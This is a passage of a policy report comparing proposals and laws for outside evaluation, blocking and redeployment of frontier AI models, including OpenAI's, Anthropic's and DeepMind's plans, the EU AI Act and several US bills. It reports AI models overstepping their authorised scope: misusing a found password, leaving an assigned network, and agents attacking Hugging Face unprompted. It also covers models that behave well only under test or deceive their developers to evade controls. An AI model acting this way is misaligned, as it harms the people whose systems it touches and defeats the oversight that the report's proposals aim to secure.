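Khan accepts that there is legitimate value in not putting a single government censor between a company and its product, and thinks public disclosure combined with liability for severe harm would be workable for most of what the blueprint covers. This approach is weakest against catastrophes, because a lawsuit can compensate people for many kinds of damage but can't undo a biological attack or a loss of control over a powerful model.

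Khan suggests matching CAISI's funding to the number of models it must evaluate, or replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension. Khan also questions why the blueprint relies on private assessors for its periodic reviews, when there are only about five frontier developers and the government could assess them itself.

### Anthropic's framework

The proposal in Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (a count of the arithmetic done in training) and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These thresholds would leave out startups and most academic work.

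The framework covers four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and the automation of research where it could speed up or worsen the other three. Developers would test for each and publish the results, along with a report on their overall risk at least every six months.

A covered developer would also have to regularly engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, have access to the developer's most capable models and receive reasonable answers to its questions. It would then publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the developer's main conclusions. The developer generally could not restrict what the evaluator published, except to protect confidential information. This is stricter on developers than Anthropic's October position, which reserved a right to approve the reports of new evaluation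 partners.

A government agency would read all these documents and could act if it found one of four violations:

1. The developer has not completed and published the required system cards, risk reports or independent evaluations.
2. The evaluator was not disinterested or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do a proper evaluation.
4. The risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that the developer's models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm in one of the four categories, even with safeguards active.

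Possible remedies include fines and a ban on deploying further covered models until the developer corrects the violation. In extreme cases, the agency could seek restrictions on models already in use. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would likewise give the Commerce Secretary emergency authority to suspend models, according to PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act* summary.

Anthropic then offers several ways to limit the agency. Congress could require it to sue for a remedy instead of imposing one itself, with fast-track cases or temporary orders for imminent dangers. Congress could forbid the agency to act on its own view of the risk, so that only the four violations could justify a remedy. It could also require the agency to hold equally capable models to the same standards, whoever built them, and give developers expedited court review of any remedy.

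These remedies and limits are options, listed under a heading about "possible approaches" to blocking or deterring unsafe models. Legislators could combine them in different ways, or begin with a lighter version and strengthen it later. Amodei took a firmer position in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published the same day. He compared frontier models to aircraft and wrote that their release "should be blocked or reversed" if they fall short of high safety standards. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) went further, describing his proposal as an agency with the power to block a release "from Day 1".

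The comparison with aircraft is slightly misleading. An airliner can't carry passengers until the Federal Aviation Administration has certified its design, so if the agency does nothing, the aircraft stays on the ground. Anthropic's framework doesn't generally require developers to get approval before releasing a model, so a developer could go ahead unless the responsible agency identified a violation and obtained a remedy in time. In this report's terms, Anthropic proposes a veto by order rather than binding sign-off.

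### How much would rest on the evaluator's finding

If Congress had adopted the limit on the agency's own judgment, the agency could have stopped a model only when somebody else made the finding that allowed it to. Suppose the agency's scientists thought a model was dangerous, but the developer reported that the risk was acceptable and a qualified evaluator with enough time and access agreed. The agency could not have blocked the model.

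Anthropic has a good reason for offering this option. An agency that can block any model it considers too risky could block one because its maker had annoyed the president, then describe the decision as technical. A published finding by an outside evaluator is harder to fabricate. However, if the evaluator makes a mistake in the developer's favour, it becomes very hard to correct.

The evaluator's wording would matter too. "Significant risk of catastrophic harm" is a demanding standard, and evaluators often can't tell whether a model meets it. An agency that received a report as inconclusive as Apollo's on GPT-6 Astra would have no finding to act on, although it might argue that three days was too little time. An evaluator might also hesitate to write a sentence that could stop a product worth billions. The choice of evaluator is therefore critical, and Anthropic suggests that the government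 could randomly assign highly rated evaluators in high-stakes cases.

A second evaluator might help. Anthropic requires "at least one" evaluator, and if two evaluators examined the same model and only one found a significant risk, the wording of the violation would probably allow the agency to act. A legislature that wanted this result would do better to say so in the statute.

### Hassabis's standards body

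On 14 July Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, proposed a standards body for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. The AI body would also get most of its money from industry, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

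At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the reviewing body had shown that its assessments worked, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The requirement would apply wherever the developer was based and whether or not it let people download the model. The body could also coordinate a slowdown in development among the leading companies if the danger became serious enough.

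The later stage comes closer to binding sign-off than either of the other two proposals, because a model that failed the mandatory assessment could not lawfully be offered to American customers. That is stricter than the comparison with self-regulation suggests, although the voluntary first stage is mild. The standards body could block a model by declining to pass it, whereas the agency Anthropic proposes would have to find a violation after reading reports written by others.

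Hassabis also pays more attention to the behaviour that matters in redeployment, suggesting tests for deception and for attempts to get around safety guardrails. Developers would help write the early tests, but the body would eventually build its own and keep them secret so a developer could not train a model to pass them. Secrecy would be especially useful in redeployment, where the developer already knows which test the model failed.

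Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed the plan, and Axios reported that two other rival executives, Altman and Elon Musk, praised it. Within three days the White House was reviewing a FINRA-style proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was involved in developing, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, who cite Bloomberg. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that Hassabis hoped to have the body running before the end of the year.

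A voluntary review is easier to endorse than the mandatory one that might follow it, and the essay leaves out much of what would make the mandatory stage fair. Hassabis doesn't say who would decide that the assessments were ready to become compulsory, what would happen if the body had not finished after 30 days, or where a developer could appeal.

### The argument for audits that gate release

Until recently Amodei favoured transparency laws over approval rules. He thought nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so detailed rules would probably have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers. He now believes some dangers are clear enough to regulate directly, and his main evidence is the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

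The basic argument for a power to block is that some harms are too large to deal with afterwards. Governments stop companies from selling untested drugs rather than relying on lawsuits after people die. If a frontier model could cause comparable harm, publishing an evaluator's objection isn't enough, because many of the people at risk will never read it and can't choose whether somebody else uses the model.

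Competition strengthens the argument. Hassabis describes the industry as being in an intense commercial and geopolitical race. A developer that delays a doubtful model bears the full cost of the delay, while much of the harm from a bad release would fall on other people. If every developer has to pass the same audit, a cautious one doesn't lose customers to a rival that skipped it. A shared audit helps less with redeployment, because rivals' models are already on sale and the developer loses business every week its own model is off the market. But that pressure is also a reason for someone other than the developer to decide when the model returns.

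Binding sign-off would also reverse the incentive that advisory testing gives developers to keep testing short. If release depended on a convincing result, the developer would want the evaluator to have more time, more transcripts and more staff to talk to.

The evidence an evaluator would need may not exist. Khan points out that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control. An evaluator that insisted on proof could keep every powerful model off the market, while accepting whatever developers could supply would make the audit a formality. Amodei acknowledges that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, so he would confine their power to four specific risks. Loss of control is one of the four, so this limit narrows the power without solving the measurement problem.

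### A withdrawn model comes back

Suppose a developer withdraws a model for exceeding its authorised scope. While repairing a customer's software, the model came across an administrator's password and used it to change another system that nobody had asked it to touch. The developer retrains the model and wants to sell it again. In the developer's own tests, the rate of overstepping has fallen from 6 in 100 tasks to 1 in 1,000.

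Neither design would necessarily require a new evaluation of a retrained model. OpenAI would let the law set the threshold for re-evaluating later versions. If that threshold depended on capability, a retrained model that was no more capable than before could avoid re-evaluation. Under Anthropic's design, evaluators would work regularly rather than before each release, and a developer would have to publish a new system card only if the model was materially more capable than its earlier ones or had materially weaker safeguards. The retrained model might meet neither condition, and it could be back in use for months before the next risk report covered it.

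A law could close this gap by requiring an evaluation whenever a developer re-releases a model withdrawn for dangerous behaviour, or releases a close descendant of it. The table assumes that such a rule exists and that Congress has adopted all of Anthropic's optional limits on the agency.

| What happens | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator accepts the fix | The developer publishes the findings and may release | The developer may release, and the agency can't act on its own doubts |
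| The evaluator objects | The developer may release if it publishes the objection and its response | The agency can sue if the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophic harm |
| The evaluator lacks access | The developer may be able to release once the deadline passes | The agency can sue over the lack of access |
| The evaluator runs out of time | The developer may release without penalty | The agency can sue over the lack of time, but the model may return unless a court stops it |

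The two designs give nearly the same result when the evaluator accepts the fix. CAISI would not formally approve the model, but customers would treat a clean report as approval. Neither company proposes general legal immunity for a developer that has complied. The designs differ significantly if somebody later discovers that the retraining only taught the model to behave well under test. CAISI could publish a correction, but Anthropic's agency could go to court only with a new finding or evidence that the evaluator had lacked time, access or competence.

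When an evaluator objects to a release, the two designs differ less than one might expect. Suppose the evaluator reports that the model still oversteps in unfamiliar situations and should not work without supervision. Under the blueprint, the developer could publish the report, promise closer monitoring and release the model. Under Anthropic's framework, the agency would have to show that the report amounted to a finding of significant catastrophic risk before it could block the release. Misusing a customer's password is serious but far from catastrophic, and GPT-6.1 Astra's faults, as OpenAI described them, would probably not have met the standard either. If legislators want a veto over redeployment to cover this kind of behaviour, they will have to set a lower threshold for models that have already crossed a red line.

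If the evaluator finds a catastrophic risk, Anthropic's agency could ask a court to fine the developer or keep the model off the market. But one of the remedies, a ban on deploying "further covered models", has a drafting problem, because the developer's lawyers might argue that a returning model isn't a further one.

Anthropic's design does best on access. If a developer hands over a retrained model but refuses to explain how it retrained it, the evaluator can measure how often the model oversteps but can't tell whether the company trained it on very similar tests. Under Anthropic's design, the agency could act on that refusal without proving that the model is dangerous. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI could report the refusal, but the blueprint doesn't list the materials CAISI could demand or say that the deadline would stop running while it waited for them. A developer might even benefit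 from answering slowly. Access is a real problem under voluntary testing. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic itself declined in September to submit its latest model to a British safety institute.

Under OpenAI's design, the model returns to the market if time runs out. Anthropic's design would make it a violation to give the evaluator too little time, so a developer that did so would take a legal risk. But to keep the model off the market, the agency would still have to notice the violation, file a case and win at least a temporary order. If it was overworked or unwilling to sue, the model would return under this design too. Only a rule like Hassabis's mandatory assessment would keep the model off the market when nobody acted.

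### Deadlines, defaults and appeals

If a model cannot be released until an agency approves it, the agency could block it by never answering. It would not have to give reasons, and the developer would have no decision to challenge in court. A deadline for the agency's decision prevents this. Developers also need to be able to plan. In July, after several models had gone through federal testing before the rules were complete, Lehane argued that the process had to be consistent and repeatable.

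A deadline needs a rule about when the clock starts. If it starts when the developer first submits the model, the evaluator loses time waiting for missing documents. If it starts only when the agency declares the submission complete, the agency can delay the start indefinitely by continuing to request documents. A reasonable compromise would be to publish a list of required materials and pause the clock only while the developer is late in providing one of them.

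The law must then say what happens if the agency doesn't decide in time. OpenAI would let the developer release the model, which protects developers from a slow agency but leaves the public with the risk. Khan's extension would split the burden of delay between developers and the public, but the law would need to limit the extension and say what happens when it runs out. Refusal by default protects the public from unexamined models, but it also keeps some safe models from people who would benefit from them.

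The default need not be the same for every model. Letting a new model go ahead after a fair period is at least defensible, because the evaluator may have no particular reason to think it is dangerous. A model awaiting redeployment was withdrawn for a known fault, and the developer holds most of the evidence about whether that fault is gone. The case for keeping the model withdrawn until an evaluator has checked the fix is therefore much stronger, provided the evaluator has the staff to do so promptly.

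If the agency has to sue before it can block a model, the model can normally stay in use until the court rules, but if the agency can issue an order that the developer has to challenge, the model normally stays off the market. Speed matters a great deal either way. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, so a six-month case could end after the model had been replaced. A developer might win only after its model was obsolete, or an agency might win only after customers had used a dangerous model for most of its commercial life.

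Anthropic suggests a temporary order that lapses unless a court upholds it within a set period. This is a sensible way to handle imminent dangers, because the agency can act before the harm occurs but must soon justify the order in court. Judges would still have to decide technical disputes quickly, perhaps with the help of an independent expert.

Anthropic would let only the developer appeal, so a company could go to court if the agency blocked a safe model. But if an evaluator wrongly accepted a dangerous model and the agency couldn't act on its own view of the risk, nobody could directly challenge the evaluator's conclusion. Congress could let the agency order a second evaluation by a different evaluator whenever it had specific, published reasons to doubt the first. One mistaken report would then no longer decide the outcome, though the agency still could not block a model merely because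 it disliked the evaluator's conclusion.

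## What current laws, orders and bills let outside bodies do

As of December 2026, no American law requires an outside body to approve a frontier model before its developer releases it. China has such a rule for public AI services, and the European Commission can restrict a model once it is on the market. The other measures are voluntary schemes, state laws on transparency and audits, and bills that Congress has not passed.

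Many of these measures provide for an independent audit, which is different from approval of a model. An auditor of procedures checks whether a company has a safety policy, follows it and keeps honest records. A company could pass such an audit and then release a dangerous model because its policy allowed the release. Approving a model means deciding whether that model, with its safeguards, should go into use. The table shows audits and approval separately.

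| Instrument | Who evaluates | When | What they judge | Does the finding bind? | Who can stop deployment | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 (US) | National Security Agency and other agencies | Before release | A model's cyber abilities | No | Nobody, under the order | In force, framework unpublished |
| White House Accord (US) | An outside auditor | Unspecified | A company's internal controls | No | The developer | Signed, voluntary |
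| SB 813 and AB 1405 (California) | Private verifiers and auditors | Not a condition of release | Mainly developers' practices | Not on release | Nobody, under these laws | Signed |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | An independent auditor | Yearly | A developer's compliance | Not on release | Nobody, under the audit rule | Law, audits start in 2028 |
| EU AI Act | The Commission's AI Office or its experts | Mainly after release | A model, or its provider's compliance | Yes, once the Commission requests measures | European Commission | In force |
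| Generative AI rules (China) | The provider or a hired assessor, then the regulator | Before public launch | A service, mainly its content | Yes | Cyberspace Administration of China | In force |
| FRONTIER Act (US) | Private verifiers with a federal licence | At least every six months | A developer's procedures and mitigations | No | Commerce Secretary, if catastrophe is imminent | Bill under revision |
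| American AI Security Act (US) | National Security Agency | Before release | A model's cyber and weapons-related abilities | Generally, if the agency meets its deadline | Federal government | Bill in committee |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | No routine evaluator | After an incident | The incident | A shutdown order binds | Homeland Security Department | Bill in committee |
| National AI Charter Act (US) | Government testers | Before release | A high-risk system | Yes | Federal government | Outline, no bill |

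### The federal order and its secret framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order sets up voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). It directs agencies to write a framework under which a developer can give the government a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, such as firms that run critical infrastructure. The order states that the framework does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

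The review covers particular models, but only their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside can therefore catch a mistake. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory assess the models, while the agencies keep the final decision. That would improve the evidence about hacking, but not about faults like GPT-6.1 Astra's.

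It's unclear how voluntary the arrangement is in practice. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, reports that the White House decided to keep the framework secret. She notes that the government has no statutory power to make a company hand over a model, short of invoking the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. But she thinks developers have probably calculated that resisting would be worse for them than complying. During this period, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected users for two weeks, and the government used a different power, export control, to shut down Anthropic's models for nineteen days.

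De Mooy wants a published maximum review period, release by default when it ends, and a short list of possible outcomes, each with written reasons. A developer could then tell a recommendation from an order, whereas at present it may know only that officials are unhappy. That uncertainty would be especially awkward for a developer trying to return a model to service, because there is no public account of what would satisfy the reviewers or where to appeal a refusal.

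The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, is also voluntary. In *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, Tam groups it with the order's framework as part of the administration's preference for industry-led safeguards. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Each company would still decide whether to release a model, whatever the auditor found.

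### State laws that audit the company

Since January 2026, California's main frontier AI law, SB 53, has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that because companies know the most about managing the risks, the law lets them design their own practices, but makes them disclose the evidence and gives public bodies ways to check it. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later rules and does not regulate the decision to release a model.

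Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires an independent audit of each covered developer's compliance every year from 2028. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. A proposed successor would add annual outside audits, with fines of up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. A yearly audit can expose a developer that skips its own tests, but it is a poor way to decide whether to redeploy a model, because the model could be withdrawn, redeployed and obsolete between one audit and the next.

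California's SB 813 began in 2025 as a plan for the state to recognise private bodies that would certify developers against safety standards. AB 1405 began the same year as a plan for a register of AI auditors, with rules on their conduct. Governor Gavin Newsom has signed both. Neither law seems to contain a shutdown power, because on 18 November the state published recommendations for emergency shutdowns and baseline safety standards. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* lists these recommendations among proposals that nobody has yet enacted.

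### What the European Commission can do

The EU's AI Act comes closer to a veto. It puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations does. These developers must evaluate their models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. They must also notify the Commission when a model reaches the threshold, but they don't need permission to release it.

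Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The Office can do so when a developer's documents don't settle whether it has complied, or to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. It can demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code.

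Under Article 93, the Commission can then request that the developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk about which the evaluation raised "serious and substantiated concern", or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer ignores a request, Article 101 allows the Commission to fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since 2 August 2026.

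This is a veto by order, so the model stays on sale unless the Commission acts. The power has two advantages for redeployment. First, the Act's idea of systemic risk covers serious effects on public health, safety and fundamental rights as well as mass death, so the Commission wouldn't have to wait for a catastrophe. It can also ask for a specific repair without withdrawing the model. But Article 93 doesn't require a fresh evaluation before a withdrawn model returns. The Commission would have to make that a condition of the measures it requested or the commitments it accepted from the developer.

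Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also promise to send the AI Office a safety report on each covered model before release, and in many cases to bring in external evaluators. The office can raise objections, but developers do not need it to approve the report before they launch.

### China's prior approval of public services

China already has a form of binding sign-off. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have applied to services offered to the public since August 2023. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, a provider of a public chatbot needs to register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before launch.

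The numbers come from TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024 that China has since developed into a national standard. The provider, or an assessor it hires, needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks. It tests the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. For a separate test of refusals, the provider prepares at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, then draws at least 300 from each set. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second.

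Western proposals could usefully borrow the test for wrongful refusals, since a model can look safe by refusing nearly everything. But the 31 risks are mostly kinds of content: text that undermines state power or "core socialist values", discriminates against a group, infringes somebody's rights or gives unreliable answers in sensitive fields. An assessor asks the model a question and judges the reply.

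We can infer little from that about whether a test for dangerous dispositions would work. In UK AISI's simulation, GPT-6 Astra overstepped during a long task in which it had tools and a reason to leave its assigned network. A bank of questions wouldn't reproduce those conditions. The pass marks would also be far too lenient, because a model can pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000, whereas a model that attacked outsiders in one task out of ten would be unusable. The rules also don't cover a developer's internal use of its own models.

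China's experience shows that a government can require services to register before launch and process hundreds of them that way, but it isn't evidence that officials can recognise a model that behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested.

### The FRONTIER Act's two outside checks

The most detailed American bill is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. OpenAI supports the bill's audit provisions, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026).

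The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a developer's duties grow with its size. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years. It would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, comply with it, and hire an auditor every year to check that its procedures followed the framework.

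A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to retain an independent verification organisation. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license these private bodies. The verifier would judge whether the framework, the company's governance and its measures against known risks were adequate, a harder question than whether the company had followed its own rules. In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, King supports this design because it keeps detailed technical standards out of the statute, where they would soon be out of date.

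The verifier would work on much better terms than Apollo, which had three days with GPT-6 Astra. It could demand unredacted records and access to systems and staff, and it would cover the developer's internal use of models as well as public releases. It would report at least every six months, sending each report to the government and the developer at the same time so that the developer could not rewrite the findings before officials saw them. The developer could still redact the public version.

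The developer would then have 14 days to tell the verifier what it was doing about the recommended corrections, and the verifier would have another seven to say whether that was adequate. The developer would have to send the government that opinion by day 30. The bill would fine a developer up to $1 million a day for refusing access, missing a report or misleading the government. But rejecting a correction isn't a listed violation, so a developer whose verifier called its safeguards inadequate could keep the model on sale as long as it filed its paperwork on time.

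The first qualification is that the Under Secretary would write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action". An ambitious official might try to interpret that phrase broadly, although it appears among the rules for verifiers. The second, more important qualification is that a large developer would have a legal duty to follow its own framework. If the framework ruled out deploying a model above some level of risk, the Attorney General could ask a court to hold the developer to it. Voluntary promises like those in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would therefore become enforceable where they concern catastrophic risk as the Act defines it. The developer could rewrite the promise, but it would have to publish a justification for any material change within 30 days, and the framework would still have to meet Commerce's minimum requirements.

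### The mitigation standard

Verifiers would apply the bill's standard of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer meets it if its precautions ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction or a cyber weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

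The natural reading of this is a comparison of expected values. Suppose a model would bring $10 billion in benefits and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $100 million, so the model passes. If the chance were 1 in 50, the expected harm would be $20 billion and the model would fail.

Some such weighing is unavoidable, since a rule that allowed no catastrophic risk would keep every powerful model off the market. But this version allows a model to pose more danger the more useful it is. In the first example, the developer could leave out a cheap safeguard that would halve the risk and still meet the standard, because the benefits already exceeded the harm a hundred times over. Verifiers would also need to forecast a model's economic value, an unusual skill for a security tester, and estimate the probability of events like loss of control, for which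 no accepted measure exists. Two competent verifiers' estimates could easily differ by a factor of a hundred.

The definition also leaves out most ordinary misbehaviour, so faults like GPT-6.1 Astra's would matter to a verifier only as evidence that something much worse might happen.

### How a verifier loses its licence

To get a licence, an organisation would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of its tests and methods. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if the plan turned out to be misleading, if the organisation failed to follow it in an important respect, if the organisation lost its independence, or if its methods became obsolete. The last ground is useful because a verifier that kept relying on tests that models had learned to recognise could lose its licence before anyone was hurt.

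A verifier would also lose its licence if the models it had verified fell below the mitigation standard, unless it could show that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to carry out. This gives verifiers a strong reason to put every weakness in writing. The incentive may be too strong, since a report with 60 recommendations protects the verifier better than one with only the three that matter. A verifier that wrongly condemned a safe model would face no matching penalty.

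Revoking a verifier's license penalizes the verifier but does not take the model out of service. The developer would need to find another licensed verifier, and the Under Secretary could order a new assessment if he or she doubted the old findings. The Under Secretary could use that power at any time, including after a serious incident or a substantial modification to a model. It comes close to the compulsory check on a repaired model that OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals leave out, but the Under Secretary would not be required to use it, and the model could stay in service during the assessment.

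### When the government may act against a model

Under the bill, only the Secretary of Commerce could stop a model, and only after finding that its development, deployment or internal use presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that is present or impending. A verifier that reached this conclusion would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary could act without a verifier's finding. In one version of Anthropic's framework, by contrast, the agency can't rely on its own view of the risk.

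The process has two stages:

1. **A provisional order** takes effect as soon as the government serves it, on the strength of a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close. The order lasts 45 days at most.
2. **A final order** needs a written finding with facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on the facts at that time.

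The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the provisional order. The Secretary would then have 30 days to decide. If the developer applied on the tenth day and the Secretary took the full 30, only five days would remain to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed. Courts could hear constitutional claims at any time, but other claims only after a final order, which a lawsuit would not automatically suspend. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

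Parts of this would suit redeployment well. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary would have 14 days to answer a developer's application to lift it. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would also cover any model the developer made by modifying the suspended one, and later models trained substantially on the suspended model's outputs. This would stop a developer from avoiding the order by releasing the model under a new version number.

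However, a suspended model could return without proof from the developer or anyone else that the fault was gone. It would return whenever the Secretary failed to renew the order. The Secretary would also have to lift the order once the danger was no longer imminent, even if the verifier still considered the developer's precautions inadequate.

The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect against improvised shutdowns, but it would also make a mistake in the trigger more serious, because officials who found the trigger too narrow could not use another statute for the same purpose.

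### Fathom's objection

Fathom, a nonprofit that developed and promotes the idea of licensed verifiers, welcomed the bill the day it was introduced. But Fathom (2026) also said that a priority for improving the bill was to give the government tools to make companies close gaps in their safeguards early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, similarly complains that the government would see a lot but could act only on large events.

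The bill would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and three of the four kinds count even if no harm has occurred. One is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, outside a test and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Under Secretary might learn of such an incident, order a new assessment and receive a list of necessary corrections some weeks later. If the developer declined to make them, and catastrophe was likely but not yet impending, the bill gives officials no clear way to require them.

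How much this matters depends on how a Secretary would interpret "impending". OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face without human direction, and a cyberattack of that kind is one of the listed dangers. A Secretary could have argued that the next target might be a hospital network or a power grid, though a more cautious one would have waited for better evidence. Fathom's objection is strongest when the deterioration is slow, with each version of a model slightly less controllable than the last and never an obvious emergency.

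The high threshold makes it harder for an official to redesign companies' products on the basis of speculative forecasts, or to threaten to do so for political reasons. But Congress could still attach modest consequences to findings the bill already requires. For example, it could let the Under Secretary order a developer to make a correction that its verifier had recommended, with a quick appeal to a court. It could also bar a model withdrawn after a serious incident from returning until the verifier accepted the repair.

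### The rival House proposals

The American AI Security Act would attach such consequences from the start. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 10 November. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model, and information on its training, safety tests and deployment plans, before its first release and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30. MeriTalk reports that developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deployment, so federal officials could in effect order corrections to a particular model.

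The bill nevertheless lets a developer deploy if the government misses its deadline. It is therefore as vulnerable to staff shortages as OpenAI's blueprint, but much stronger when the reviewers finish on time. Its main weakness for redeployment is that the NSA would examine only cyberattacks and chemical, biological and radiological weapons. A model withdrawn for deceiving its users might have to repeat the review after retraining, but it could pass without anyone checking whether it still deceived them. Gottheimer argues that private testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. This argument is more persuasive for weapons than for deception, where groups such as Apollo do some of the leading work.

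The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would let the government recall AI systems but would not restrict their release. Under the terms described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), developers would have 15 days to tell the Homeland Security Department about a covered incident. Once it had consulted the Commerce Department and intelligence officials, Homeland Security could make the developer slow the system down or switch it off. Defying an emergency order would carry a penalty of up to $20 million a day. The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing to train. If the operator offers a system to others, the system must also have earned the operator at least $500 million in the previous year.

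Lieu and his co-sponsor introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, but the bill might not have covered that attack. It covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing and involve a system the developer offers to others. The attack began inside an evaluation and involved a model OpenAI had not released. Legislators who want to cover such cases will have to write rules for internal use and for tests that go wrong.

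Other proposals are at an earlier stage. Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act would require high-risk systems to be shown safe in isolated government facilities and to win federal approval before release. This would be full binding sign-off, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the proposal is a framework, not an introduced bill, and doesn't define an "AI company". The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced the outline of another bipartisan safety bill, which Representatives Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published on 19 November. Eleven days later Amodei proposed legislation that would let the government block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown,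 Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act is being revised. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections. By 1 December, Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The *Roundup* mentions no hearing or vote on the bill.

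As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing their own transparency, outside audit and incident reporting requirements on developers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as targets, so Illinois could have lost its audits before the first one took place. Trahan's revision would instead override only weaker state laws, and would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. She released a summary on 19 November, but there was still no bill text a week later.

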